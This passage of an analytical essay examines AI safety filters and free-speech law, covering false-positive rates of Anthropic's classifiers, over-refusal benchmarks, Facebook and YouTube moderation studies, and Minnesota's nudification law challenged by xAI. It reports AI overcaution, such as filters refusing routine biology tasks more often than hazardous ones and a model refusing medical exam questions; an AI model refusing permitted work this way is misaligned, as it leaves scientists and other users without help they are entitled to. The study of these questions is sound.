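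The 3,000 would still be better off in one important way, because they would know they had been blocked and could rephrase the question, ask another company or complain. An engineer who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend a week on a bad design. The other 999,700 answers also lose value, since nobody can be sure whether theirs was weakened. And outsiders cannot check a claim of "very few false positives" if the filter leaves no sign when it acts.

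A government that required hidden limits would also face a constitutional problem, because the lack of notice counted against Rhode Island in *Bantam Books*. Anthropic had no constitutional duty to notify its users.

Later evidence suggests that making blocks visible to users broadened the filters less than Anthropic had feared. By September, its help page listed the development of advanced AI among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, even though users could now see those blocks. The company discourages probing in another way, by charging users for requests in those categories even if the filter blocks them before the model produces any output. This makes repeated probing expensive, but a biologist also pays for some questions the filter wrongly refuses. Users can report a wrong block through a feedback button, though the help page does not give the number who have.

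### How often narrow classifiers go wrong

Anthropic has published more exact error rates for an earlier and much narrower filter, the constitutional classifier. Its engineers write a list of rules, called a constitution, about which content is permitted and which is forbidden. A language model uses the rules to generate examples, and the engineers train the classifier on those examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cautious prototype filter refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. An improved version refused about 1.74%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase is only about 19 conversations, so chance could have affected the figure considerably.

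Part of the improvement came from a longer list of harmless subjects. The constitution for chemical weapons permits "explaining the properties of household chemicals", so the person who asked about a headache and bathroom cleaners should get an answer. The increase in wrong refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the low average understates the effect on chemists.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that checks suspicious requests twice. The first check, which takes very little compute, uses the main model's internal activity to send about 5.5% of traffic to a more thorough classifier. The system then decides based on the combined score. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

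The new system's rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% the researchers report for their own version of the older design. They also compare it with the 0.38% of a year earlier, which suggests a larger improvement, more than sevenfold. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Anthropic accepted slightly more blocking in return for a filter that needs less computing power and that attackers found harder to defeat.

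If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the final system caught 90% of those, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean that it flagged between four and five harmless requests for each harmful one. A law requiring a filter this narrow would be far easier to defend against a charge of overbreadth than one requiring Fable 5's original biology filter.

Most of the difference between the two comes from what Anthropic set them to block. The narrow classifiers looked for help with weapons, whereas Fable 5's filter at launch covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content that its rules do not cover, so blocking a harmless virology question is not an error if the rules cover virology. The amount of harmless material a filter blocks therefore depends on the breadth of its rules as well as its error rate. Llansó warned that even a faultless filter enforces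 somebody's rule, and better engineering would not stop a filter from blocking harmless material that its rules cover.

### Testing for wrongful refusal

Researchers call a model's refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The best-known early tests for it, such as XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), consist largely of harmless questions that sound alarming.

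Those tests are now mostly too easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on prompts from ten public collections and found little room left for improvement on the classic over-refusal sets. On Anthropic's own test of sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai. A reader could not tell from those figures that the same model was refusing medical exam questions a month later.

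Tests also score partial answers differently. According to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), the newer FalseReject test gives full credit for a safe partial answer to a harmless question, while XSTest counts a partial refusal as an error. An answer that names the cleaning products to keep apart but omits the chemistry could pass FalseReject and fail XSTest.

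The newer tests focus on professional work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that inspection of an attached file would show to be a toxin.

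Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters, which blocked the request before the model had examined the data. The filters seemed to react to words such as "pathogen", which appeared more often in the routine tasks.

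These results show that a filter that relies mainly on the wording of a request can burden honest scientists, who describe their work plainly, while missing a careful wrongdoer who avoids suspicious words. They do not show that filters generally stop more good science than bad, because the researchers made the test about as hard as they could by choosing routine tasks that sounded dangerous and deliberately hiding the hazards.

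A refusal rate alone cannot distinguish good judgement from excessive caution, since a model that refused everything would also refuse every weapons request. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore supplements its 141 biology prompts with a separate set of 15 that any well-designed model should refuse. Under its standard, a low refusal rate on the 141 counts in a model's favour only if the model refuses at least 95% of the 15.

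Even counting refusals is difficult. Many researchers do it by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked this method against human readers and found that it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Okonkwo and colleagues relied partly on such phrases, so the older models in their study may have refused somewhat more often than reported. Fable 5's refusals were easier to count because the API labelled them.

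Evidence about political questions is more limited. Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides on 150 topics. It scores refusals separately from even-handedness because a model that refused to write for either side would be even-handed but unhelpful. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

Other bias tests may overlook refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined 67 answers to prompts involving nationality that a search for typical phrases had marked as refusals. It confirmed 63 as refusals, all from one model, Llama 3.1. A test that rated only the content of answers would have left those 63 out. The other four were long, substantive answers about North Korea that contained one of the phrases.

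The available tests cover subjects like snake venom far more thoroughly than they cover whether a chatbot will discuss a massacre. This gap matters more for the law than its size might suggest, because American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. A legally required filter that wrongly blocked even a few questions about a government's history would be hard to defend.

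### Answering in part

A company can also reduce the damage from wrong blocks by giving people part of what they asked for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes a training method for doing this. It teaches a model to judge whether its own answer would be safe, whereas ordinary refusal training teaches it to judge from the request whether the user means harm. During training, the model loses points for unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gains points for being helpful, either directly or by pointing to a safer alternative.

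The person with the headache shows why training on outputs might work better. A model trained this way can give him the safety advice without the quantities whether he is a cleaner or a poisoner, while a model trained to detect bad intent has to predict which he is.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it had trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, more helpful overall, and less harmful when it made a mistake. These are the company's own results, but other researchers are pursuing similar approaches. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe and informative responses, and proposes that models still refuse but also explain why and offer constructive alternatives.

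In the cost rule, partial answers and fallbacks mainly reduce c, the cost of each mistake. Neither helps a professional who needs exactly the part that the model leaves out. Partial answers also bring back the problem of notice. If the model doesn't say that it has omitted something, a user may think the answer is complete, as Anthropic's users would have done under the hidden limit.

A well-trained model also cannot help if a separate filter stops the request first. In the tests by Wintermute and colleagues, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined 4%.

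### What nobody has counted

Companies choose which of these numbers to publish. Anthropic has released an estimate per session, a percentage reduction and several test results, which show that it blocked a great deal of harmless material. These figures don't include how many harmless requests Fable 5's filters blocked for each harmful one. Independent researchers can send a model exam questions, but they cannot see what real customers asked or which customers meant harm. Exam questions are also written more clearly than most people's messages, so a filter may treat them differently.

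Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. An outside panel could use those records to estimate the missing ratio, although its members would then be reading people's medical questions.

No record would include the questions that people have stopped asking. Suppose 1,000 biologists each send ten requests a week and the filter blocks every request. If half the biologists give up, the number of blocks falls from 10,000 to 5,000 a week and the company's overall block rate falls too, although the filter is as strict as before. A chilling effect can therefore make a filter look better. A survey could reach the scientists who left, but it would miss those who never tried the model because they had heard that it refuses biology questions.

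## What platforms learned from checking before and after publication

Researchers can measure some of this self-censorship on social platforms by comparing communities that check posts in advance with similar ones that don't. American prior restraint law does not bind private platforms, but their experience could still matter in court as evidence. If a government defended a law that required filters, a judge might ask, as Burger did in *Nebraska Press*, whether a milder measure would have worked, and platforms have tried several on millions of people.

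### Approving posts in Facebook groups

The people who run a Facebook group can turn on "post approvals", so that other members see a post only if a group leader accepts it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, followed 233,402 groups between March and July 2021, of which 8,767 turned the setting on. They matched most of these with groups that had similar levels of activity and trouble but did not change their settings, and compared each pair over four weeks.

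In the groups that adopted approvals, published posts fell from about 80 a day to about 30, with no such drop in the matched groups. Leaders approved about 63% of submissions in the average group, but rejections explain only part of the fall. Members also submitted less, trying to post 76 times on the first day and 58 times on the twenty-eighth. So more than 20 of the roughly 50 daily posts that disappeared were never submitted. This is a rare count of a chilling effect, although the researchers could not tell whether members held back bad posts or posts of every kind.

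The posts that appeared seem to have been better. They averaged about 13.4 comments instead of 7.6, though total comments fell because there were fewer posts. Members reported 0.10% of posts to moderators, down from 0.75%, while the matched groups' rate fell only from 0.78% to 0.60%. Reports fell even in the groups that approved nearly everything, which suggests that the prospect of review alone discouraged some bad posts.

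As a rough estimate from these averages, a group without approvals would get 80 posts a day and, at a report rate of 0.60%, would see a reported post about every two days. With approvals, it would see about one a month, but it would also have 50 fewer posts a day, or roughly 110 fewer for each reported post it avoids. Many of the missing posts may have been advertisements or repeated questions, and leaders would have deleted some of them later anyway. The leaders of a gardening group might reasonably accept that loss, but a legislature would find it much harder to justify requiring approvals in every group.

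The comparison probably makes approvals look slightly more effective than they are. Groups tended to adopt the setting just after a surge of complaints, and some of that trouble might have died down anyway. Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

### Deleting comments straight after posting

The same researchers studied removal in a second paper, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022). Facebook's software gave each comment a score for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, the software hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If the score passed a higher threshold, it deleted the comment at once and warned the commenter.

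A comment just above the deletion threshold is nearly the same as one just below it, so any difference in what happens next is probably due to the deletion. The researchers used this comparison to estimate the effect of deletion in a set of 412 million comments that 1.3 million American users made in the summer of 2022.

First offenders whose comments fell just short of deletion had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the next week. Deletion reduced that by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced the number of comments people posted by 4.6, from an average of 13. Four weeks later the researchers could no longer detect a drop in commenting, but rule-breaking was still lower.

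Deleting a comment also affected other people. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion reduced later violations by almost one on average, from about 1.5. Most of that effect remained when the researchers excluded the original commenter. Those threads also lost about 13 of the 28 comments they would otherwise have attracted, so some harmless conversation disappeared along with the violations. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no clear effect anywhere.

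Blackstone expected punishment to deter abuse and leave everyone else free to publish, and for individual users these results come fairly close to what he expected. But the researchers counted violations by what Facebook's systems later hid or deleted, so a user who learned to word threats in a way the software missed would seem to have stopped making them. The study also covers only comments near the thresholds, and it compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing. Because Facebook warned the author whenever it deleted a comment, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the warning.

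### Asking people to reconsider

A platform can also interrupt a user without blocking anything. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a prompt that appeared when Twitter users were about to send a reply that software had scored as offensive. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. The trial ran for six weeks and included 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

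Prompted users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than unprompted users, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20. Their total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt does not seem to have driven people out of conversations. Strangers' responses to prompted users were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1% for unprompted users).

After seeing the prompt, people sent 69% of the replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers read a sample of 100 revisions and found that only 37 were less offensive than the original. Many users had changed nothing of substance or had put asterisks in a swear word, and three had made the reply nastier. The prompt stopped or softened about 17% of the replies it interrupted, and it worked less well on people who had seen it before.

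Under the cost rule, a prompt has a very small c, because a person whose harmless reply triggers it loses only a second or two. It also has a small d, because anyone determined to send the reply still can. Prompts therefore suit mild harms that people commit in anger. A chatbot could use one when somebody asks for a cruel joke about a named classmate. A prompt would be nearly useless against someone planning a poisoning, because he has already thought about what he is doing.

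### Content ID and disputes that people never file

YouTube has run a large automatic filter, Content ID, since 2007. Copyright owners supply copies of their works, and the system compares users' uploads with digital fingerprints of those copies. Owners choose in advance whether to block a matching video, track its audience or take its advertising revenue. They take the revenue in more than 90% of cases, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, so the video usually stays up but the uploader loses income.

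In 2025 the system handled about 2.5 billion claims. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them and won 67% of those disputes, according to YouTube's transparency report. That comes to about 13 million disputes and 8.5 million wins. If every undisputed claim was correct, about one claim in 300 was wrong. YouTube treats low dispute rates as a sign that its automatic tools are well tuned.

But an uploader may accept a wrong claim for many reasons. A home video might earn only a few cents, too little to justify a dispute with a record company. Someone who used ten seconds of a song in a parody may not know that the law allows it. Others fear that if they keep contesting a claim and lose, their whole channel could receive a copyright strike. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed social media creators and found that most censored or adjusted their work before posting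 it, partly because they feared penalties and could not make use of appeals. Videos that creators decide not to upload produce no disputes. EFF adds that unhappy users can hardly leave, because YouTube has no real rival.

If 5% of the undisputed claims were wrong, a figure invented for illustration, there would be about 124 million such errors, almost fifteen times the number of disputes that uploaders won. The dispute rate would be the same as if every undisputed claim were correct.

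The 67% is no better as an estimate of error. It is pushed up because people dispute the claims they expect to defeat, as film exhibitors did in Maryland. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim also expires if the copyright owner doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days. Some owners presumably let valid claims expire because the money is too small to bother with.

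A better way to measure errors is to upload material whose legal status the tester already knows. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private videos in *Out of Tune*. They considered the technology advanced but criticized the institutional arrangements around it. A fingerprint can show that a video contains a certain recording, but not whether the claimant owns that recording or whether the uploader had a right to use it.

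### When European law allows an upload filter

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed this weakness in *Poland v. Parliament and Council*. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless the platforms make their best efforts to, among other things, keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul this requirement, arguing that platforms could meet it only by screening all uploads in advance.

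The judges accepted much of Poland's premise. They agreed that automatic filtering limits freedom of expression, and The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) highlights that they saw no real alternative to it at present. They still upheld the requirement in April 2022 because they found that the directive included the necessary safeguards, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022).

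The most important safeguard concerns accuracy. The directive obliges platforms to leave lawful uploads available, including quotation, criticism and parody. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union therefore ruled out any filter that might not adequately distinguish unlawful from lawful content. A filter that reacts to ten seconds of a song cannot distinguish a pirated copy from a parody. If it blocks both, it suppresses expression that the directive protects, and the owner's copyright does not justify that loss.

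The judges added that a platform cannot be required to block material if it would have to make an independent legal assessment to know the material was unlawful. Users must also be able to complain and have a person review the decision. The Court treated this as extra protection against the mistakes a filter still makes, so a platform cannot justify an indiscriminate filter by offering appeals.

In practice, the ruling favours advance blocking for clear cases, such as a complete copy of a new film, and later remedies for uploads that call for judgement. It gives no figure for how many errors a lawful filter may make. It binds EU countries when they apply the copyright rules, but American courts and companies that filter chatbots by choice can only borrow its reasoning. An EU law that required chatbots to filter their answers would have to respect the same right to free expression, so the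 ruling would be an obvious starting point for judging it. A strict reading would count against a biology filter that cannot tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. A government would reply that protecting lives may justify more errors than protecting royalties.

### Meta's move towards user reports

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction from the EU's copyright law. Its software had looked for violations of every kind without waiting for complaints. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Mark Zuckerberg (2025), the company's chief executive, announced that the software would now focus on illegal and very serious material, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Meta would also require a higher level of confidence before the software removed anything. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and admitted that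 Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

According to Fortune (2025), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had worked on online harassment, objected to waiting for reports about bullying and self-harm. Someone has to see such a post before reporting it, and the first person to see it may be the one it hurts. However, Meta continued to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for reports.

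Meta's mistakes fell sharply. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Meta then began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

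The number of mistakes therefore fell much more than precision rose. A company can make fewer mistakes simply by removing less. Suppose, hypothetically, that it removes 1,000 posts with 85% precision and so makes 150 mistakes. If it cuts removals to 400 and raises precision to 90%, it makes only 40 mistakes, a fall of almost three quarters. But it also removes only 360 harmful posts instead of 850. Something like this probably happened at Meta. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's removals of hateful content fell to 3.4 million in early 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, although Meta had also loosened its rules on such content.

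Some kinds of harmful content became more common, but there was no surge. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content changed more, and Meta gave a different explanation for almost every change. The table includes a fall that Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
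|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | Users shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
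| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled, but the new policy can't be blamed for all of the increase, because Meta also changed how it measured the problem. The second and fourth quarters of 2025 are the most informative. Meta itself reported that violent content rose when it tried to reduce mistakes and fell when it adjusted its automatic detection, which supports what Zuckerberg said about a trade-off. SMEX cautions that Meta's reported stability may mislead, because the January changes also affected what counts as a violation, so posts that the new rules allow are no longer counted as harmful even if they upset many people.

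Better software can ease the trade-off. Meta credits large language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that in early tests, AI systems caught more than twice as much adult solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These are the company's own figures, and they cover content that is fairly easy to define.

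### What carries over to AI

Platform reviewers normally judge a finished post, and its author knows what it said and can argue that it broke no rule. An AI filter that blocks a prompt evaluates only a private request. If it blocks a question about mixing bathroom cleaners, nobody can know whether the answer would have been a safety warning or instructions for making toxic gas, because the model never wrote it.

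This makes it harder to count mistakes. Meta estimates its precision by having people label a sample of the posts it has acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). An AI company could do something similar by letting the model answer a sample of blocked prompts internally and asking reviewers whether those answers would have done harm. Its figures would then reflect what the filter prevented, instead of relying on guesses from the prompts alone about what users wanted.

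Relying on user reports works poorly for chatbots when the user wants the harmful answer. Meta can rely on reports for less serious posts because other people see them. In a private chat, only the person who asked sees the answer, and someone who wanted instructions for making poison is unlikely to report receiving them. Reports work better when the output hurts or disappoints someone who sees it, such as a user who received bad tax advice or a dentist who discovers a false story accusing them of fraud.

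The Facebook studies suggest that AI users will change their behaviour when a company blocks or warns them. A warning might discourage someone from asking for threats against a neighbour, but it might also discourage the person with the headache from asking about chemicals again. On Facebook, researchers could detect such effects by comparing groups with and without approvals. An AI company could make a similar comparison by applying a new filter to some customers before others and counting how many harmless questions each set of customers then asks. It would be reckless, though, to delay a filter against weapons for this purpose.

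Human approval is too slow for conversation, since half of the groups that used it took more than about 2.7 hours to accept a post. That delay would be tolerable when deciding whether to give a virologist wider access to a model.

YouTube's handling of repeat uploads may be more useful. In the second half of 2023, YouTube automatically stopped over 4 million videos that copied material it had already removed after a copyright request. Somebody had complained about the original, so the filter only had to recognise a copy. An AI company could similarly stop its chatbot from repeating the accusation against the dentist once he had shown it was false. But a chatbot words its answers differently each time, so the filter would have to recognise the claim itself, and it might also block a news report about the dentist's successful lawsuit.

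All of this evidence comes from insults, threats, copied songs and similar material. Such posts usually do more damage as more people see them, so a platform that removes one after a hundred views has still protected everyone who would have seen it later. Instructions for a biological weapon could do their damage even if only one person read them, and none of these studies measured that kind of harm.

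## Whether liability suppresses more than blocking does

The platforms in those studies mostly decided for themselves how much to remove. An AI company that victims can sue or the state can fine still designs its own filter, but a missed harm may cost it far more than a wrongful block. Blackstone expected penalties after publication to leave lawful speech alone, while Mayton thought they could silence more people than an injunction does. Which view holds for AI depends largely on the size of the penalty and on what the state has to prove about the company's knowledge or care.

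Users have no First Amendment claim against a company that blocks too much because it fears a lawsuit. But a judge could strike down the liability law that caused the company to overblock if AI outputs are protected speech, a question courts have not settled.

### Why courts ask what a publisher knew

Eleazar Smith ran a bookshop in Los Angeles, where an ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, whether or not the shopkeeper knew what was in it. A court sentenced Smith to jail, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold cites in defence of readers. Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller under this rule would stock only the books he had inspected, so the rule would also keep lawful books off the shelves if nobody had had time to read them. He called this self-censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately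 administered".

He contrasted books with food. A state may punish a grocer who unknowingly sells bad food, because the Constitution does not specially protect the sale of food. The comparison shows why the dispute in *Garcia* over whether a chatbot is a product matters. Strict liability, which applies regardless of knowledge, intent or carelessness, is unremarkable if a chatbot is like food but suspect if its answers are like books.

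*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) extended this reasoning to damages. In March 1960 the newspaper had printed a full-page advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The advertisement contained several small errors, such as misstating how many times police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him. A jury awarded him $500,000, a thousand times the largest fine allowed under Alabama's criminal libel law.

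The Court ruled that a public official cannot collect damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The justices reasoned that critics who had to guarantee every fact would also hold back true statements that they doubted they could prove or could not afford to defend.

The Court gave its fullest recent explanation of this protection in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Colorado convicted him of stalking without proving that he understood that the messages were threatening. The justices held, seven to two, that the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his messages as threats of violence.

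True threats have no First Amendment protection. Justice Elena Kagan was concerned about people who aren't making threats but worry that a jury might think they are. If an honest mistake carries the same penalty as a deliberate threat, cautious people will avoid saying anything that sounds angry. They can speak more freely if the state has to prove recklessness, because a misjudgement alone won't convict them. Kagan acknowledged that this requirement will let some people who make real threats escape punishment. It works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's safety margin, leaving some harmful speech unpunished so that people don't give up harmless speech.

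The buffer is hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. A rule that required knowledge of each answer would rarely make the company liable. *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) suggests looking instead at what the company knew after somebody complained. If the dentist tells a company that its chatbot keeps inventing a fraud conviction for him, and the company does nothing, it can no longer say it didn't know. This works for an error the chatbot repeats, but not for a harmful image it makes only once.

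### Minnesota's penalty for each fake image

Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" has no such protection. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on August 1, 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service to let a user "nudify" an image. Nudifying means altering an image to show an identifiable person with an intimate body part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it was theirs. Services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. The text doesn't require anyone to prove that the provider knew about the image or was careless.

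A company that earned one cent per edited image would lose money on average by allowing any edit with more than a one-in-50-million chance of drawing the maximum penalty. Few edited pictures of people carry so little risk. A judge could impose much less than the maximum, but a company that has to set its filter in advance cannot count on that.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and its image tool Grok Imagine, sued on July 27. It argued that the law was an overbroad restriction on speech because of its content. The statute's "intimate parts" include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, the company contended that the ban therefore reached shirtless men, harmless pictures of people in swimwear, and satire. Its example was an AI image of Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker and the former New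 Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The company also objected that the law made no exception for people who consented or for medical and artistic images.

xAI's objection to strict liability was that it would chill even a provider that prohibits nudification and enforces the prohibition. The company already forbids users to nudify real people, and it has sued users whom it accuses of evading its safeguards. The U.S. Justice Department filed a statement in the case on August 18. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the department took no side on whether to suspend the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

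xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota by the time a judge ruled on the request to suspend the state's nudification law, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). The company said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added other restrictions to Grok Imagine there. It also reported that moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users had risen by more than 10%.

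The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law regulates a tool, not speech, and that xAI could adjust the tool at little cost. It says that someone who wants a satirical picture of a shirtless politician can still make one in Photoshop, and that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. It also argues that the law exempts parody, because it covers only images that a reasonable person would believe.

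The point about Photoshop has some force, because a satirist already knows what he wants to show and has other ways to show it, whereas the person with the headache cannot answer his own question about cleaners. The exemption for parody is less reassuring. The company behind Grok has only seconds to judge whether a picture would fool a reasonable person, and since it could owe $500,000 for a wrong guess, it will refuse many pictures that a jury would recognise as jokes. The low cost of adjusting the tool doesn't answer the free speech objection either, since collateral censorship happens because an intermediary loses little by giving up other people's expression.

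On strict liability, the state answered that xAI "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". The company had said that in 2026 alone it suspended about 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The state concluded that xAI knew how to find illegal uses of its tool and had still failed to stop them. If that is right, the state could probably prove carelessness, so it isn't obvious why the statute needs to punish careful providers too.

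The lawyers also argued that xAI had no right to speak for its users, because it wants to stop them from making the images that the law forbids. But if Grok refuses to make a swimwear picture, the user may not know that a state law was the reason, and is unlikely to sue over one picture. The publishers in *Bantam Books* could challenge Rhode Island's letters because they had lost sales, but nobody has a similar stake in a picture that Grok never made.

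### Two refusals and a pause

In *Order*, Judge Donovan Frank (2026) refused in July to suspend the law before it took effect. xAI had requested the suspension only three days beforehand, nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank thought the delay suggested that any harm was not immediate.

On September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the rest of the lawsuit. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, he wrote that if xAI "genuinely feared irreparable harm" it would have acted more quickly. He found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. Ticong reports that xAI had not convinced the judge that it would soon lose money or users, and that he considered the changes to Grok. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the lawsuit, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.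 Gizmodo quotes his promise that the constitutional issues "deserve, and will receive, full consideration".

A company that promptly censors itself is less likely to be fined, so it has a weaker claim to urgent help from a court. People who can no longer make lawful pictures still lose something, but they were not parties to the case. A court applying a test that focuses on the company's losses can therefore miss most of the chilling effect.

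xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, suspended the law while the appeal continues. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and told the court that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against such images. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

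The same court's earlier decisions make the order harder to interpret. In February it let Minnesota keep enforcing a ban on political deepfakes, partly because the legislator challenging that law had waited 16 months to seek an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In another case that the state cited, the court held that judges may not presume irreparable harm just because a lawsuit concerns free speech. The judges may have thought the nudification law was probably unconstitutional or considered a three-month delay excusable. No ruling on the constitutional questions appears to have followed by early December.

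Minnesota's law was in force for about two months without any judge deciding whether it was valid. In *Teitel*, the court ruled that a slightly shorter delay was too long for film censorship in Chicago, but that limit doesn't apply to Minnesota's law because it imposes a penalty and does not require a licence. xAI was partly to blame for the delay, but a user who wanted a lawful picture in August had no more protection than a cinema audience waiting for the censors.

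### What the changes to Grok show

The Minnesota law in form punishes after the fact, since no official approved or rejected individual pictures. But a provider that is liable regardless of what it knew can protect itself only by stopping an image before anyone sees it. The state's lawyers themselves described the law as "targeted blocking" and objected that xAI's proposed alternatives, including the federal Take It Down Act, were "downstream fixes rather than upstream solutions". Grok is a clear example of liability leading to advance blocking within weeks.

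It is much less clear how much lawful expression Minnesotans lost. Suppose Grok used to stop 50 of every 1,000 editing prompts from the state. After a 10% rise, it would stop 55. xAI would report the same percentage whether the extra five were all attempts to undress a classmate or all swimwear advertisements. The company also had a reason to emphasise the burden, since it was asking a court to lift it.

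xAI's policy makes the change more puzzling. If its safeguards had already stopped every nudified picture of a real person, disabling nudification in Minnesota would have made no difference. So either the safeguards were letting through pictures that the policy forbids, or the Minnesota version of Grok also blocks pictures that the policy allows, such as a politician without a shirt. Catching more forbidden pictures would be a benefit of the law, and blocking permitted ones would be a cost. The 10% may include both.

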